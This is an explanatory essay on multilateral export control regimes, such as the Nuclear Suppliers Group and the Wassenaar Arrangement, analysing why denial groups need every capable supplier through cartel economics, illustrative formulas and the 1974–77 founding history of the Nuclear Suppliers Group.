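# Why export control regimes need every capable supplier, and how they bring new ones in

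## Export control regimes and who belongs to them

An export control regime is an informal group of states that agree on a list of sensitive goods and on guidelines for refusing to export them. There are four main ones today. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear material and technology, the Australia Group covers the ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town where governments agreed to set it up in 1995, covers conventional arms and a long list of civilian goods with military uses.

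All four regimes work by restricting supply. Their members only try to keep missile parts out of a government's hands, whereas a treaty or a security guarantee might persuade it that it does not need a missile. Brockmann (2019), in *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that export controls alone cannot stop a determined state with even modest industry from getting missiles or nuclear weapons. They can make the effort slower and more expensive, which leaves time for diplomacy, sanctions or harsher measures. Even this depends on the buyer having few other suppliers, so a regime's membership matters about as much as its rules.

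Much of what the regimes control is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists lasers common in car making and shipbuilding among the entries that members revised that year. A capable supplier is a state whose firms can make a controlled item well enough, and in large enough numbers, to replace a refused sale. A country with one laboratory that can build three good centrifuges cannot supply a buyer who needs thousands. An outside supplier is a capable supplier that has not accepted a regime's rules. For military drones, for example, Brockmann named China and Israel in 2019 as the main exporters alongside the United States, and neither belongs to the MTCR.

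### How a refusal works

Each regime starts with a list of the items it controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement's list has two parts, which its secretariat describes as 22 categories of military equipment and more than 1,000 dual-use items, in fields from special materials to electronics and aerospace. Entries usually set a technical threshold, so that only the more capable versions of an item need a licence. The MTCR's best-known threshold is the ability of a missile or drone to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Members apply a strong presumption of denial to systems that reach it, and decide case by case on less capable systems and dual-use parts.

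A regime's list has no legal force until governments write it into their own law. In September 2026 the European Commission updated the EU's dual-use list to reflect decisions that members of Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the NSG had made in 2025, and extra commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar. The additions include some chipmaking equipment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

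When a firm in a member state receives an order for a machine on the list, it applies to its own government for a licence. Officials consider the destination and the security situation around it, the buyer's credentials and the stated use, then approve or refuse the licence. No regime body votes on the sale, and no other member can block it. If the officials refuse, their government notifies the other members. If the buyer has also asked a rival firm in another member state for a quote, that firm's government can see the earlier refusal when the firm applies for a licence.

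Under the no-undercut rule, members are expected not to sell what another member has refused to sell to the same buyer. Brockmann describes the rule as a pledge to consult the member that refused before approving such a sale, and in most cases it commits the second government to refuse as well. Wassenaar is the exception. Its founding document provides that a denial notice "will not impose an obligation on other participating states to deny similar transfers". A Wassenaar member that approves the sale only has to inform the one that refused. Wassenaar's list is also the one that covers lithography machines, the tools that print circuits onto silicon, so the loosest version of the rule applies to some of the most contested goods.

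The system also depends on governments sending their notices on time. In 2002, American government auditors found that 65 percent of MTCR members were failing to report denials promptly. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* cites this figure and adds that slow or missing reports remain a problem. Secure electronic systems have since fixed part of the trouble, but governments are still reluctant to show sensitive intelligence to every member. Brockmann, who interviewed regime delegates, found that states often share such information only with close partners, in private.

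Lists also have gaps, because a buyer can order an item that falls just under a threshold or that nobody has thought to list. All four regimes therefore provide for "catch-all" controls, which let a government demand a licence for an unlisted item if it has reason to think the item will end up in a weapons programme. How well these controls work depends on the information available to the government.

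### Consensus without a treaty

Members of the regimes make political commitments rather than sign treaties, and no court or inspectorate enforces those commitments. Separately, UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to have export controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Many governments meet that duty by copying the regimes' lists, which are public.

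Each regime decides by consensus, so any member can veto a new list entry or a new member. According to SIPRI, Russia has been using its veto over list entries. Changing a list often takes two to four years. In June 2019, Wassenaar's members had 102 national proposals and papers under discussion.

Suppliers outside the regimes still affect what members decide to control. At Wassenaar, if buyers can already get an item from non-members, that counts against adding it to the control list. This criterion is known as foreign availability. The NSG has no such formal test. Brockmann thought the Wassenaar criterion was especially relevant because of China's growing abilities in the new technologies that members were considering for control.

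The criteria for joining differ between regimes. Wassenaar members consider whether a candidate produces or exports arms or industrial equipment, whether it already uses the Wassenaar lists, what its non-proliferation record is, and whether its controls work. The MTCR's *Membership* page lists a lasting commitment to non-proliferation, a legally based control system and proper enforcement, but not whether the candidate makes missiles. In both groups, a single objection can keep out a candidate that meets every criterion. Italy vetoed India's application to the MTCR in October 2015, as NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* records, and India entered the following June.

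### Members, adherents and outsiders

The founding years and member counts below come from Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes*, which gives figures for the end of 2023. The totals had not changed since 2019, and 2025 statements from the Australia Group and Wassenaar give the same numbers for those two regimes.

| Regime | Founded | What it controls | Members at founding | Members now | China | Russia | India | Israel |
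|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 | Nuclear material, equipment and technology, and related dual-use items | 7 | 48 | In | In | Out, seeking entry | Out |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemicals, biological agents and equipment usable for weapons | 15 states and the European Commission | 42 states and the EU | Out | Out | In (2018) | Out |
| MTCR | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to carry weapons of mass destruction, and their parts | 7 | 35 | Out, has agreed to apply the guidelines | In | In (2016) | Out, adheres informally |
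| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | 33 | 42 | Out | In | In (2017) | Out |

Some accounts date the NSG to 1975, the year after the Indian nuclear test that prompted it. Sources disagree more substantially about whether China ever applied to Wassenaar. A 2026 SIPRI briefing states that China applied to the Australia Group, the MTCR and Wassenaar in the 2000s and that the applications stalled. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) cites a diplomatic source in Vienna who said China never applied to Wassenaar. The two may differ over what counts as an application, since China held five rounds of talks with Wassenaar, the last in 2008.

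The United States and its Western allies used Wassenaar's predecessor, CoCom (the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls), to restrict sales of military and dual-use goods to the Soviet bloc from about 1950 until 1994. Wassenaar, by contrast, has no named target, and Russia was one of its founding members.

That difference still causes trouble, because members who have not agreed on a target can disagree about which buyers are dangerous. William Reinsch, who then ran American export administration, told a Senate hearing in 2000 that for the most advanced economies in Wassenaar, China was "an important market, not a threat".

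The regimes grew quickly in the 1990s and have grown slowly since. The MTCR is the clearest example, having grown from 7 members in 1987 to 32 by 1998 and admitted three more since. Wassenaar started large and has added nine members: six small European states (Croatia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia), South Africa, Mexico and India. The NSG last admitted a member in 2013. India is the newest member of each of the other three regimes.

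Sources differ on when membership growth slowed. SIPRI describes the 2000s and 2010s as a long period of growth and consolidation, while the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls* says membership expanded through the early 2000s and stagnated from the 2010s. The MTCR's membership growth seems to have slowed earlier. The number of members is a poor measure of how much supply a regime covers. India alone probably added more to Wassenaar's coverage than six small European states did.

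States can also promise to follow a regime's guidelines without joining, which is called adherence. The MTCR has had a formal procedure for this since 2014, and four states have used it: Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. The Australia Group has two formal adherents, Kazakhstan and, since May 2025, Albania. An MTCR adherent is briefed on list changes, meets with the chair and receives some of the presentations that members give on enforcement. It has no vote, and only members receive most of the intelligence about who is trying to buy what.

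None of these formal adherents is a major arms exporter. Looser promises matter more for supply, such as those by China and Israel to follow the MTCR guidelines, and the MTCR's page lists neither country as an adherent. Brockmann and Héau point out that the rules have also spread more widely than formal adherence suggests, because many governments adopt the lists without making any declaration.

### Why critics call them cartels

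A supplier cartel is a group of sellers that coordinates what it will sell and to whom. By that definition the regimes are cartels, and critics have long used the word as an accusation. Since the regimes were founded, critics have objected to their secrecy, exclusive membership and discrimination against outsiders. Thirty states belong to all four regimes, and most are Western and industrialised, which reinforces the impression of a closed club. China, followed by several developing countries, has complained in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that the regimes unduly restrict trade for peaceful purposes.

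India, once sceptical of the export control regimes, joined three of them between 2016 and 2018, and its standing as an export destination improved with key suppliers, above all the United States. Membership seems to bring easier access to controlled goods and a say over who else gets them.

Export control regimes differ from commercial cartels in how membership affects sales income. Oil producers who agree to pump less sell fewer barrels at a higher price, so each can earn more, and buyers still get oil. An export control regime aims to deny a buyer the goods at any price, so a member that turns down an order loses the sale. The member gains security in return, but states that never joined enjoy much of that too. American drone makers have complained for years that Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) limits make them lose business to Chinese and Israeli competitors.

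The no-undercut rule matters for the same reason. A government will find it hard to keep refusing sales if its partners' firms take the orders instead.

The distinction is less clear when a government wants to hold back a rival's industry as well as its army. SIPRI attributes the American restrictions on advanced chips for China since 2018 to a desire both to limit Chinese military power and to preserve American technological leadership. When preserving that leadership is a motive, restraint can bring a commercial return by slowing a competitor, and the critics' word fits better.

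A denial group and a price cartel also differ in how much outside supply they can tolerate. Suppose the world's factories make 1,000 machines of some type each year, and a group's members make 950 of them. If the group is a price cartel, it is close to a monopoly, because the other 50 machines cannot meet demand and most buyers must pay what the members ask. A denial group with the same share may achieve very little. If the buyer it refuses needs 40 machines and the outside producers will sell to it, they can fill the whole order, though the buyer may pay more and wait longer.

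## How one supplier outside the group undoes a denial

How much of a refused order suppliers outside the group can fill depends on how many machines they can make, how good those machines are and how fast they can increase production. In a made-up example, a buyer wants 100 machines a year and gets 60 from supplier A, 30 from B and 10 from C. B and C could each double their output if they had the orders.

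If A alone refuses, B sells 60 and C sells 20, so the buyer still gets 80. If A and B both refuse, the buyer gets 20 from C. If all three refuse, it gets none. The table also shows what the refusals cost the suppliers.

| Who refuses | Machines the buyer still gets | Sales the refusers give up | Sales given up per machine denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 3.0 |
| A and B | 20 | 90 | 1.1 |
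| A, B and C | 0 | 100 | 1.0 |

When A acts alone, it gives up three sales for every machine it keeps from the buyer, because B and C supply the other two. C has only a tenth of the sales at first, but when it finally refuses, the buyer loses another 20 machines, as many as it lost when A refused.

These results depend on B and C having spare capacity. If their order books were full and they would not divert machines from other customers, A's refusal would leave the buyer with 60 fewer machines a year until B and C had built new plants.

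### The cost of refusing alone

A's refusal also strengthens its competitors, because B and C double their sales to this buyer and can spend the income on bigger factories and better machines. Scholars who study how the export control regimes began call A's predicament the "dual dilemma". If no state controls exports, suppliers compete for contracts and weapons technology spreads. But if one state imposes strict controls alone, its competitors take the contracts and the technology spreads anyway. The strict state also has less influence over how others sell, because it has left the market. For example, a country that exports reactors can make inspections a condition of the contract, but only while buyers still want its reactors.

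Brennan (2025) argues in *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Leadership* that the United States is losing its dominance in nuclear exports and, with it, its ability to steer non-proliferation and safety norms. This supports a link between sales and influence. It is weaker evidence about refusals, since a country can lose reactor sales for reasons unrelated to export controls, such as price.

A government may still want to refuse alone. It might think that 20 fewer machines are worth 60 lost sales, or it might want to show its disapproval, which it can do without C's cooperation. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) traces the second idea to Jonathan Bingham, an American congressman who argued in 1979 that export controls can send signals as well as weaken adversaries.

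### How long a refusal lasts

Now suppose that A and B keep refusing, and that C starts from 20 machines a year and grows by 50 percent annually. Its output goes from 20 to 30, then 45, then about 68, and passes 100 after four years. The general formula for the time to full replacement, in years, is:

t = ln(N / (q × K)) / ln(1 + g)

N is the number of machines the buyer wants each year, K is C's starting yearly output and g is that output's yearly growth rate. The quality of C's machine relative to A's, which the buyer was refused, is q. At q = 1 the machines are equally good, and at q = 0.5 the buyer needs two of C's to do the work of one of A's. With N = 100, K = 20 and g = 0.5, full replacement takes about 4 years at q = 1 and 5.7 years at q = 0.5.

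Halving the quality therefore adds only 1.7 years. The growth rate matters more. At 20 percent a year, C would need almost nine years to replace machines of equal quality, and at 100 percent a little over two. A and B's refusal may well raise C's growth, because it leaves C a customer who will buy everything it makes. If that raised growth from 50 to 80 percent, the four years would shrink to 2.7.

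The buyer still gets only about 163 of the 400 machines it wants over the first four years. This is the delay Brockmann had in mind when he argued that controls can leave time for diplomacy. Whether the delay is enough depends on how the refusing governments use it.

Two of the formula's assumptions often fail. One is that quantity can make up for quality. A factory can run two slow machine tools in place of one fast one, but two inaccurate gyroscopes will not guide a missile as well as one accurate gyroscope. If a task has a hard technical threshold, a machine that falls short of it has a q of zero, so C can replace the refused supply only by improving the machine, not by making more machines.

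The other concerns N. The buyer's industry may want 100 machines a year while its army needs only 15. If the refusing states care about the army and the buyer's government can direct machines to it, C's first 20 are enough to defeat the denial from the start.

### Foreign availability in American law

American exporters have long complained that refusing a licence is pointless when a foreign firm will make the sale. Congress gave them a legal test, foreign availability, which the Export Administration Acts of 1969 and 1979 brought into the law, according to the Foreign Service Journal article. Congress amended the 1969 Act on this point in *Public Law 95-52* (1977).

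The current test is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs most American export licensing. An exporter has to show that a comparable item meets four criteria, and three of them correspond closely to the quantities in the formula:

- The item is available in fact, meaning that the buyer's country makes it or can get it from a third country.
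- It comes from a source outside American jurisdiction.
- The source can supply enough of it to make the control ineffective. For countries such as China and Russia, "enough" means the quantity that meets their military needs, so the relevant N is the army's 15 machines and not the industry's 100.
- It is of comparable quality, judged by its function, performance thresholds and service life, among other things.

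Under the first criterion, foreign availability exists if the buyer's own factories learn to make the item, even when every foreign seller still refuses to supply it. The definition also covers only what the buyer can get now. C, which makes 20 machines a year and is growing rapidly, would not count as a sufficient source for a buyer whose military needs 100 until C's output had caught up.

An exporter has 90 days after a denial to request an assessment, and the Secretary of Commerce must normally decide within four months of the start of the assessment. If the Secretary finds that all four criteria hold, the government usually approves the licence or drops the control. The president can override that result on national security grounds, but must then "actively pursue negotiations" with the governments of the supplying countries. An older finding in the U.S. Code calls foreign availability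 "a fundamental concern" that the United States should eliminate through negotiation. Under American law, the government can thus respond to an outside supplier by ending its own refusal or by persuading the supplier to refuse too.

Exporters seem to use the procedure very little. In a *Submission for OMB Review* estimating the paperwork burden, the bureau expected two respondents. Parts of the rule are also badly out of date. As of June 2026, it still listed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all Wassenaar members, as controlled countries and provided for consultation with CoCom, which ended in 1994. The test describes the problem carefully, but its existence is poor evidence that governments act on it.

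Congress kept the idea when it replaced most of the older law. The *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* describes multilateral controls as "most effective" and unilateral controls on widely available items as generally "less effective". It directs the president to seek other governments' cooperation. It allows unilateral controls but provides that they should be limited to protecting specific American interests.

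### Why a price cartel can tolerate more outsiders

A price cartel has trouble with outsiders too, but the damage comes gradually. Economists measure it with the residual elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of sales that a cartel's members lose when they raise their price by 1 percent:

residual elasticity = (market elasticity + (1 − s) × outsiders' supply elasticity) / s

Here s is the members' share of the market. The market elasticity is the percentage by which customers cut their total purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. The outsiders' supply elasticity is the percentage by which outsiders raise their output in response to the same price rise. Members lose sales from both effects, and dividing by s expresses the loss as a share of their own sales.

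Suppose the market elasticity is 1.5, the outsiders' supply elasticity is 2, and each machine costs 100 to make. In the standard model, a monopolist's most profitable price leaves a margin, as a fraction of the price, equal to one divided by the elasticity of demand it faces. A cartel with the whole market would charge 300. With 95 percent of the market it would charge about 246, with 80 percent about 173, and with half about 125. These figures hold the shares and elasticities fixed, although in practice a high price would draw sales to outsiders. Members would lose some profit as the cartel's share fell, but a cartel with 80 percent of the market could still charge 73 percent more than its costs.

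A denial is more demanding than a price cartel because outsiders can defeat it without making any extra machines. Suppose outsiders sell 50 machines a year to harmless customers in other countries. The refused buyer outbids those customers for the 50 machines, and they turn to the members, whose governments readily license the sales. The members' total sales hardly change, so the members have little commercial reason to notice. The same swap would not matter to a price cartel, because its members do not mind which customers pay the high price.

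A denial can still work when suppliers outside the group have a large share of the market. If members make 80 percent of the world's machines and the refused buyer normally buys half of world output, those suppliers can fill at most 40 percent of its orders.

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that fewer countries can get what a weapons programme needs when nuclear suppliers form a cartel.

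### Temptation inside the group

Outsiders also make it harder for members to keep refusing. Members of any cartel are tempted to cheat. An American Economic Association article on cartels gives the example of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. Any member can make more money by pumping more oil while the others hold back production and keep the price high.

A member of a denial group faces a similar choice each time the refused buyer places an order. If it sells, it makes a gain, π. Suppose that the other members find out, that they give up and start selling as well, and that the first seller then suffers a loss, L, in every later period because the buyer now gets what it wants. Governments care less about later losses than immediate ones, so each period's loss counts for only a fraction, δ, of the loss in the period before. The total loss is δL + δ²L + δ³L and so on, which adds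 up to δL/(1 − δ). The member therefore holds back if:

δL / (1 − δ) ≥ π

Suppose a member gains 10 from a sale but loses 2 a year once restraint collapses. It will refuse the order only if its discount factor δ is at least 0.83, which means it discounts the future by no more than 20 percent a year. A government that discounts the future by 10 percent would refuse.

If an outside supplier already meets 80 percent of the buyer's needs, and the harm rises in proportion to what the buyer gets, the collapse of restraint adds only the last 20 percent, and L falls from 2 to 0.4. The member then refuses only if it discounts the future by 4 percent a year or less. The same government, with the same character and commitments, would now sell because the buyer will get most of the machines anyway.

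The outsider can also reduce the temptation, because a buyer with another source will pay less for the member's machine. If π fell by 80 percent as well, the two effects would cancel. That seems unlikely in most cases, because a buyer who is short of machines, or who prefers the member's better ones, will still pay well for them. But the formula alone does not determine which effect is larger.

L also varies among members. It is low for a government that does not consider the buyer dangerous. This is why Reinsch's remark that other Wassenaar members saw China as a market mattered so much. Those members are the most likely to stop refusing when an outside supplier appears, and once one of them sells, L falls for every member still refusing.

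### How members catch a cheat

The calculation above assumes that the other members find out about the sale. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), Stigler made detection the central problem of cartels. He assumed that firms want to collude and asked why only some succeed. He argued that a member who secretly breaks the agreement earns more than one who keeps it, so any agreement has to be enforced, and enforcement depends on detecting violations. Green and Porter point out in *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) that economists had usually explained cartels' success or failure by how concentrated an industry is and whether buyers can find substitutes. Stigler shifted the emphasis to secret price cuts by members.

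He argues that a firm is more likely to be found out the more secret discounts it gives. If each discount has a 1 percent chance of reaching a rival, a firm that gives 100 of them has a 63 percent chance of being found out, and one that gives 1,000 is almost certain to be. Cartels should therefore hold together against many small buyers and tend to fail against a few large ones. A denial group is closer to the second case, because it usually faces one buyer and a handful of orders. At the same 1 percent risk per sale, a supplier that made five secret sales would have about a 5 percent chance of being found out. The real risk per sale is surely higher than 1 percent, since a large machine is harder to hide than a discount and governments have intelligence services.

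Stigler also observed that firms can collude more easily when governments open sealed bids in public, because each firm sees exactly what its rivals offered. The buyers that export control regimes try to stop are often governments or work for them, but they have strong reasons to hide what they bought and from whom.

Without such records, a cartel has to infer cheating from customers who change suppliers, and some customers change for innocent reasons. The *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a game of dice. After three or four rounds, a player cannot tell whether the die is fair. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may be unlucky, but after 400 losses in 1,000 rounds the player would conclude that the die is unfair.

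If every member of a denial group has agreed to refuse a buyer, a single machine in that buyer's factory is evidence that something went wrong. But the members cannot easily tell how it got there. A member may have sold it knowingly, or a trading company in a third country may have bought it with a false statement about its use and passed it on. A member that sold it knowingly can therefore blame smugglers. At Wassenaar, a member's sale may not even be a violation, because a member can approve a sale that another has refused as long as it sends a notice.

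Stigler's preferred remedy for cheating in a cartel does not work very well for a denial group. A price cartel can fix each member's share of the market, inspect output and use its extra profits to compensate members who sell less than their share. A denial group makes no extra profit, so it can compensate a member who loses an important customer only out of another member's budget or with something other than cash. Stigler thought that a cartel with weak enforcement has to ask less of its members or confine itself to areas it can police. The 2018 American law similarly calls for controls that focus on core technologies.

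Stigler's model also implies that the incentive to cheat is greater in larger groups. He calculated how many sales a firm could take from any one rival before that rival became suspicious. With 20 buyers, ten sellers and customers who return to the same seller 95 percent of the time, the limit was 11.8 percent of a firm's average sales. With 400 buyers it was 1.8 percent. These limits changed little as the number of sellers grew, but a cheat can take sales from every rival at once, so the total incentive to cheat grew roughly in line with the number of rivals. Admitting C removes an outside source, but it also adds a government that might sell secretly and that the others have to watch.

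### When controlling one input is enough

So far the buyer could switch suppliers because they all sold the same machine. Economists call such goods substitutes. A denial works differently when the buyer needs several goods together, which economists call complements.

Suppose a factory needs all of five kinds of machine to run. Ten firms make each of the first four kinds, and two firms make the fifth. If those two firms refuse to sell, the factory stops, even though the other 40 suppliers keep selling. Economists would write the factory's output as the minimum of its five inputs, so cutting the scarcest input to zero cuts output to zero. A choke point is an input like this one, which production requires and very few suppliers can make.

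Farrell and Newman argue in *Choke Points* that many global networks look decentralised but depend on a single provider at a crucial point. Their example from finance is an organisation in Belgium that relays most transactions between banks.

A denial is also less vulnerable to a single defector when suppliers make complements, which are different machines that the buyer needs together. Suppose two governments each have a 30 percent chance of giving in and allowing a sale, independently of each other. If both countries make the same machine, the buyer needs only one government to give in, and the chance of that is 51 percent. If each country is the sole maker of a different machine and the buyer needs both machines, both governments have to give in, and the chance falls to 9 percent. The buyer's chance rises with each additional country that makes the same machine, and falls with each additional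 machine it needs that only another government can supply.

A group can use the same method on an outside supplier. If C's machine contains a part that only A's firms can make, A can refuse to sell C the part, or sell it on condition that the finished machine does not go to the refused buyer. When American officials assess foreign availability, they encourage exporters to report how far the foreign item relies on American technology and the value of any controlled American parts in it. A state can go further and claim authority over other countries' exports that depend on its technology, which is called extraterritorial control. In 2024 Congress did this for Iran by extending American export rules to certain foreign-made goods bound for that country if their makers used specified American technology or software, or made them in plants that were themselves products of it.

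The exception is narrow, because the makers of the choke-point input are still substitutes for one another. If two firms make the fifth machine and only one refuses to sell it, the buyer can turn to the other, as it could to B and C in the first example. A group that controls a choke point needs fewer suppliers, but it still needs every maker of that input.

Buyers also adapt by building up stocks before a refusal takes effect, redesigning their production to use less of the input, or trying to make it themselves. As long as nobody outside the group can make the input, K in the replacement formula is zero and full replacement never comes. Once an outsider has a working product, even a poor one made in small numbers, its output can grow until it fully replaces the denied supply. Later sections examine how far this has happened with the machines that make semiconductors.

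### When a new member is worth its price

A group that wants to admit C should therefore ask how much less the buyer would get as a result. A simple rule is to admit a supplier if:

r × M × v > P

M is the number of machines a year that the buyer would lose if the supplier refused, after other outsiders had replaced what they could. Existing members value keeping one machine from the buyer at v, and membership raises the chance that the supplier refuses by r. P is the yearly downside of having the supplier as a member, including any payments or concessions and the damage that another veto can do. Russia, for example, has often vetoed Wassenaar controls on technologies relevant to its own forces since 2022, according to the Scowcroft issue brief *Export Controls Beyond Security*.

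In the first example, with A and B already refusing, M is 20. Suppose that each machine denied is worth 1 to the group, that C would certainly sell if it stayed outside, and that as a member it would refuse three times in four. Admitting C is then worth 15 a year. If the group must give up 30 in return, it should wait. But C is growing by 50 percent a year, so after two years it makes 45 machines and admitting it is worth about 34. By then C also has more sales to lose and can ask for more in return. The group should probably make its offer early if it expects C to grow, but if it admits every promising newcomer, it will give vetoes to states that never become important suppliers.

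It is easy to overestimate r. However large its industry, a candidate adds nothing to the denial by joining if it would have refused anyway or if it intends to keep selling. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) listed a regime's goals and targets, along with its membership, among the conditions for effective controls. A new member that disagrees about the target may accept the rules and still approve the sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* describes difficulties in reaching consensus within the existing arrangements. If C would refuse just as reliably in return for a promise, a payment or access to a part it needs, the group can get the same denial without giving C a vote.

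Other outsiders affect the calculation through M. Suppose a fourth supplier, D, could make 90 machines a year for the buyer. C's refusal would then remove only 10 machines, because C and D together could make more than the buyer wants. If D could make 100, C's refusal would remove none, and C would not be worth admitting on any terms unless D came in as well. The group would then have to judge the two together. If D refused, the buyer would lose 80 machines, and C's refusal would then remove the last 20.

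The rule leaves out one benefit. When C stops selling, the buyer depends more on what A and B do, so their L rises and each has a stronger reason to keep refusing. This could justify paying somewhat more than C's own machines are worth, especially if one of the existing members is close to giving in.

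## Choosing the first members: the Nuclear Suppliers Group and its effect on proliferation

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and the United States had provided heavy water for it. Canada agreed to the sale before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) existed, so the reactor came without the agency's safeguards, which are inspections and accounts of civilian nuclear material. A month after the test Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" as well. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) includes a record of the conversation.

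Nuclear suppliers already had a forum, the Zangger Committee, whose members had agreed on a list of equipment that they would export only under safeguards. The committee interpreted the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. France exported nuclear technology but had refused to sign the treaty and stayed out of the committee. In March 1974, two months before the Indian test, American officials warned that the committee's members might ignore the list if they feared that France would sell the same items without safeguards.

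After the test, Kissinger chose to call a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states rather than a large public conference. Stewart (2025) writes in *Finally a functional regime*, a study of British archives, that the State Department wanted a group that was small enough to reach agreement but included all the principal suppliers. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. The Soviet Union was not yet a major nuclear exporter, but American officials thought it could become one.

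### Why the group needed France

By December 1974 Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to come. West Germany would come only if all the key suppliers did, including France, and Japan had not replied. American officials thought neither would join without France, so a French refusal would probably have left the group without three of its seven members.

It would also have lost France and West Germany, the members that mattered most. A country can get the material for a bomb by enriching uranium or by reprocessing used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. France hoped to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea, and West Germany was arranging a large nuclear sale to Brazil under safeguards that Washington thought too loose. The other four could have written strict rules for themselves while these sales went ahead.

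France had its own reasons to want some control over the trade. American officials thought it would not want new nuclear powers to erode its status, or new enrichment plants to compete with its own. It also relied on the United States for highly enriched uranium. But French officials were afraid of joining what others would call a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and of being alone against the other six once talks began.

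Jean Sauvagnargues, the French foreign minister, therefore asked for assurances, and Kissinger gave them on 18 April 1975, a week before the first meeting in London. He promised that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not apply to contracts members had already signed, and that its meetings would be confidential. French officials had predicted that the result would be the "least common denominator". George Vest, the American official in charge, replied that this was "the nature of such activities".

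Gheorghe writes that France and West Germany joined under pressure from Washington and Moscow. For France, at least, the American documents are more consistent with reassurance than with pressure.

### What France's presence cost

The main concession to France was giving up full-scope safeguards, a rule that most of the other suppliers wanted. Under this rule, a buyer must open all its nuclear facilities to the IAEA before it can import anything on the list. A country with one imported reactor and one that it built itself would have to accept inspectors at both. France would agree only to safeguards on the exports themselves and on material that came from them. France had not signed the NPT, and it objected that full-scope safeguards would impose the treaty's obligations on states that had not signed it.

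Before the September 1975 meeting, British officials believed that four of the seven governments supported full-scope safeguards and that two more would go along if France did. Canada pressed hardest for them. The United States had included the substance of the idea in its opening proposals, but Kissinger would not risk the understanding that had brought France in, and the group did not adopt full-scope safeguards as a rule.

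British officials also explored a "contamination" rule, under which any facility that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards. France suggested that a version of this would have nearly the same effect as the Canadian proposal. Under such a rule, however, a buyer could have kept a home-built plant outside safeguards by never bringing imported material into it.

A supplier can set terms for joining if the group is worth little without it and it would lose little by staying out. France was in that position in 1975, although its wish to avoid isolation limited how much it could demand. Once France had joined, the consensus rule preserved its bargaining power by letting it block each later attempt to tighten the rules.

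The other governments still got something in return for their concession. The guidelines they agreed on in November 1975 required buyers to promise not to use imports for any nuclear explosion and to protect nuclear material against theft. Buyers also needed the supplier's consent to enrich uranium above 20 percent in an imported plant. Members would use "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology and export the items on a "trigger list" only under safeguards. NonPro Archive's *Pages 9-11 from FCO 66910* (2023) summarizes a British briefing from January 1977 as crediting the group with bringing France into line with non-proliferation efforts.

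Vest told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes but would not stop a country from developing nuclear technology on its own. They also did not cover dual-use goods, which officials then called "grey area" items.

### The second round of invitations

Britain wanted the Netherlands in the group as early as June 1975, because the two countries and West Germany were partners in Urenco, a uranium enrichment company. American officials agreed in principle but worried that new members might want to reopen the guidelines, and that the Dutch might insist on selling enrichment technology only to NPT members, which would antagonise France.

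In November 1975, with the guidelines nearly finished, the seven agreed to expand in two steps. For the first step, they considered countries that had asked to join, were actual or potential suppliers, or were likely to accept the group's aims. They invited Belgium, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. In June 1976 they invited Poland and Switzerland, and put off further invitations until they had reviewed the guidelines. Switzerland waited to join until it had ratified the NPT. These additions brought the group to 15 members.

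The members also left out some obvious candidates. Australia had uranium to sell, but inviting it for that reason would have meant inviting South Africa, Niger and Gabon as well. The United States hesitated over Brazil because it was already discussing proliferation with it separately and did not want to expose those talks to the Soviet Union, which was a member. Neither reason had much to do with how much nuclear material or equipment the candidate could supply.

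The members discussed inviting developing countries that bought nuclear technology, possibly including India and Pakistan, but did not reach a decision. Inviting them would have answered the charge that the group was a rich countries' cartel, but it would also have given a veto to governments whose purchases the group had met to control.

### The pause after 1977

The members had tried to keep their work secret, and leaks to the press made that work look worse. In September 1977 they decided to publish the guidelines through the IAEA, which did so in February 1978. The State Department had been reluctant to publish rules that did not require full-scope safeguards, but it wanted to dispel talk among developing countries of a "secret cartel."

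The September 1977 meeting was the last full one for more than 13 years. Jimmy Carter, who had become president that January, cared most about stopping reprocessing, and his administration moved that effort into a new international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official responsible, later told Stewart that this had put off the question of full-scope safeguards. France argued that another meeting would revive suspicions that suppliers were ganging up on other countries, and at one point it talked of leaving the group. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to keep meeting.

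Stewart mainly blames France for the group's unfinished state, but American records suggest that others share some of the blame. West Germany also opposed full-scope safeguards in 1977, and Washington chose to let the meetings lapse once it thought it had pushed France as far as it could. By then France had agreed to cancel the reprocessing plant for Pakistan, a concession the Carter administration may have valued more than another meeting.

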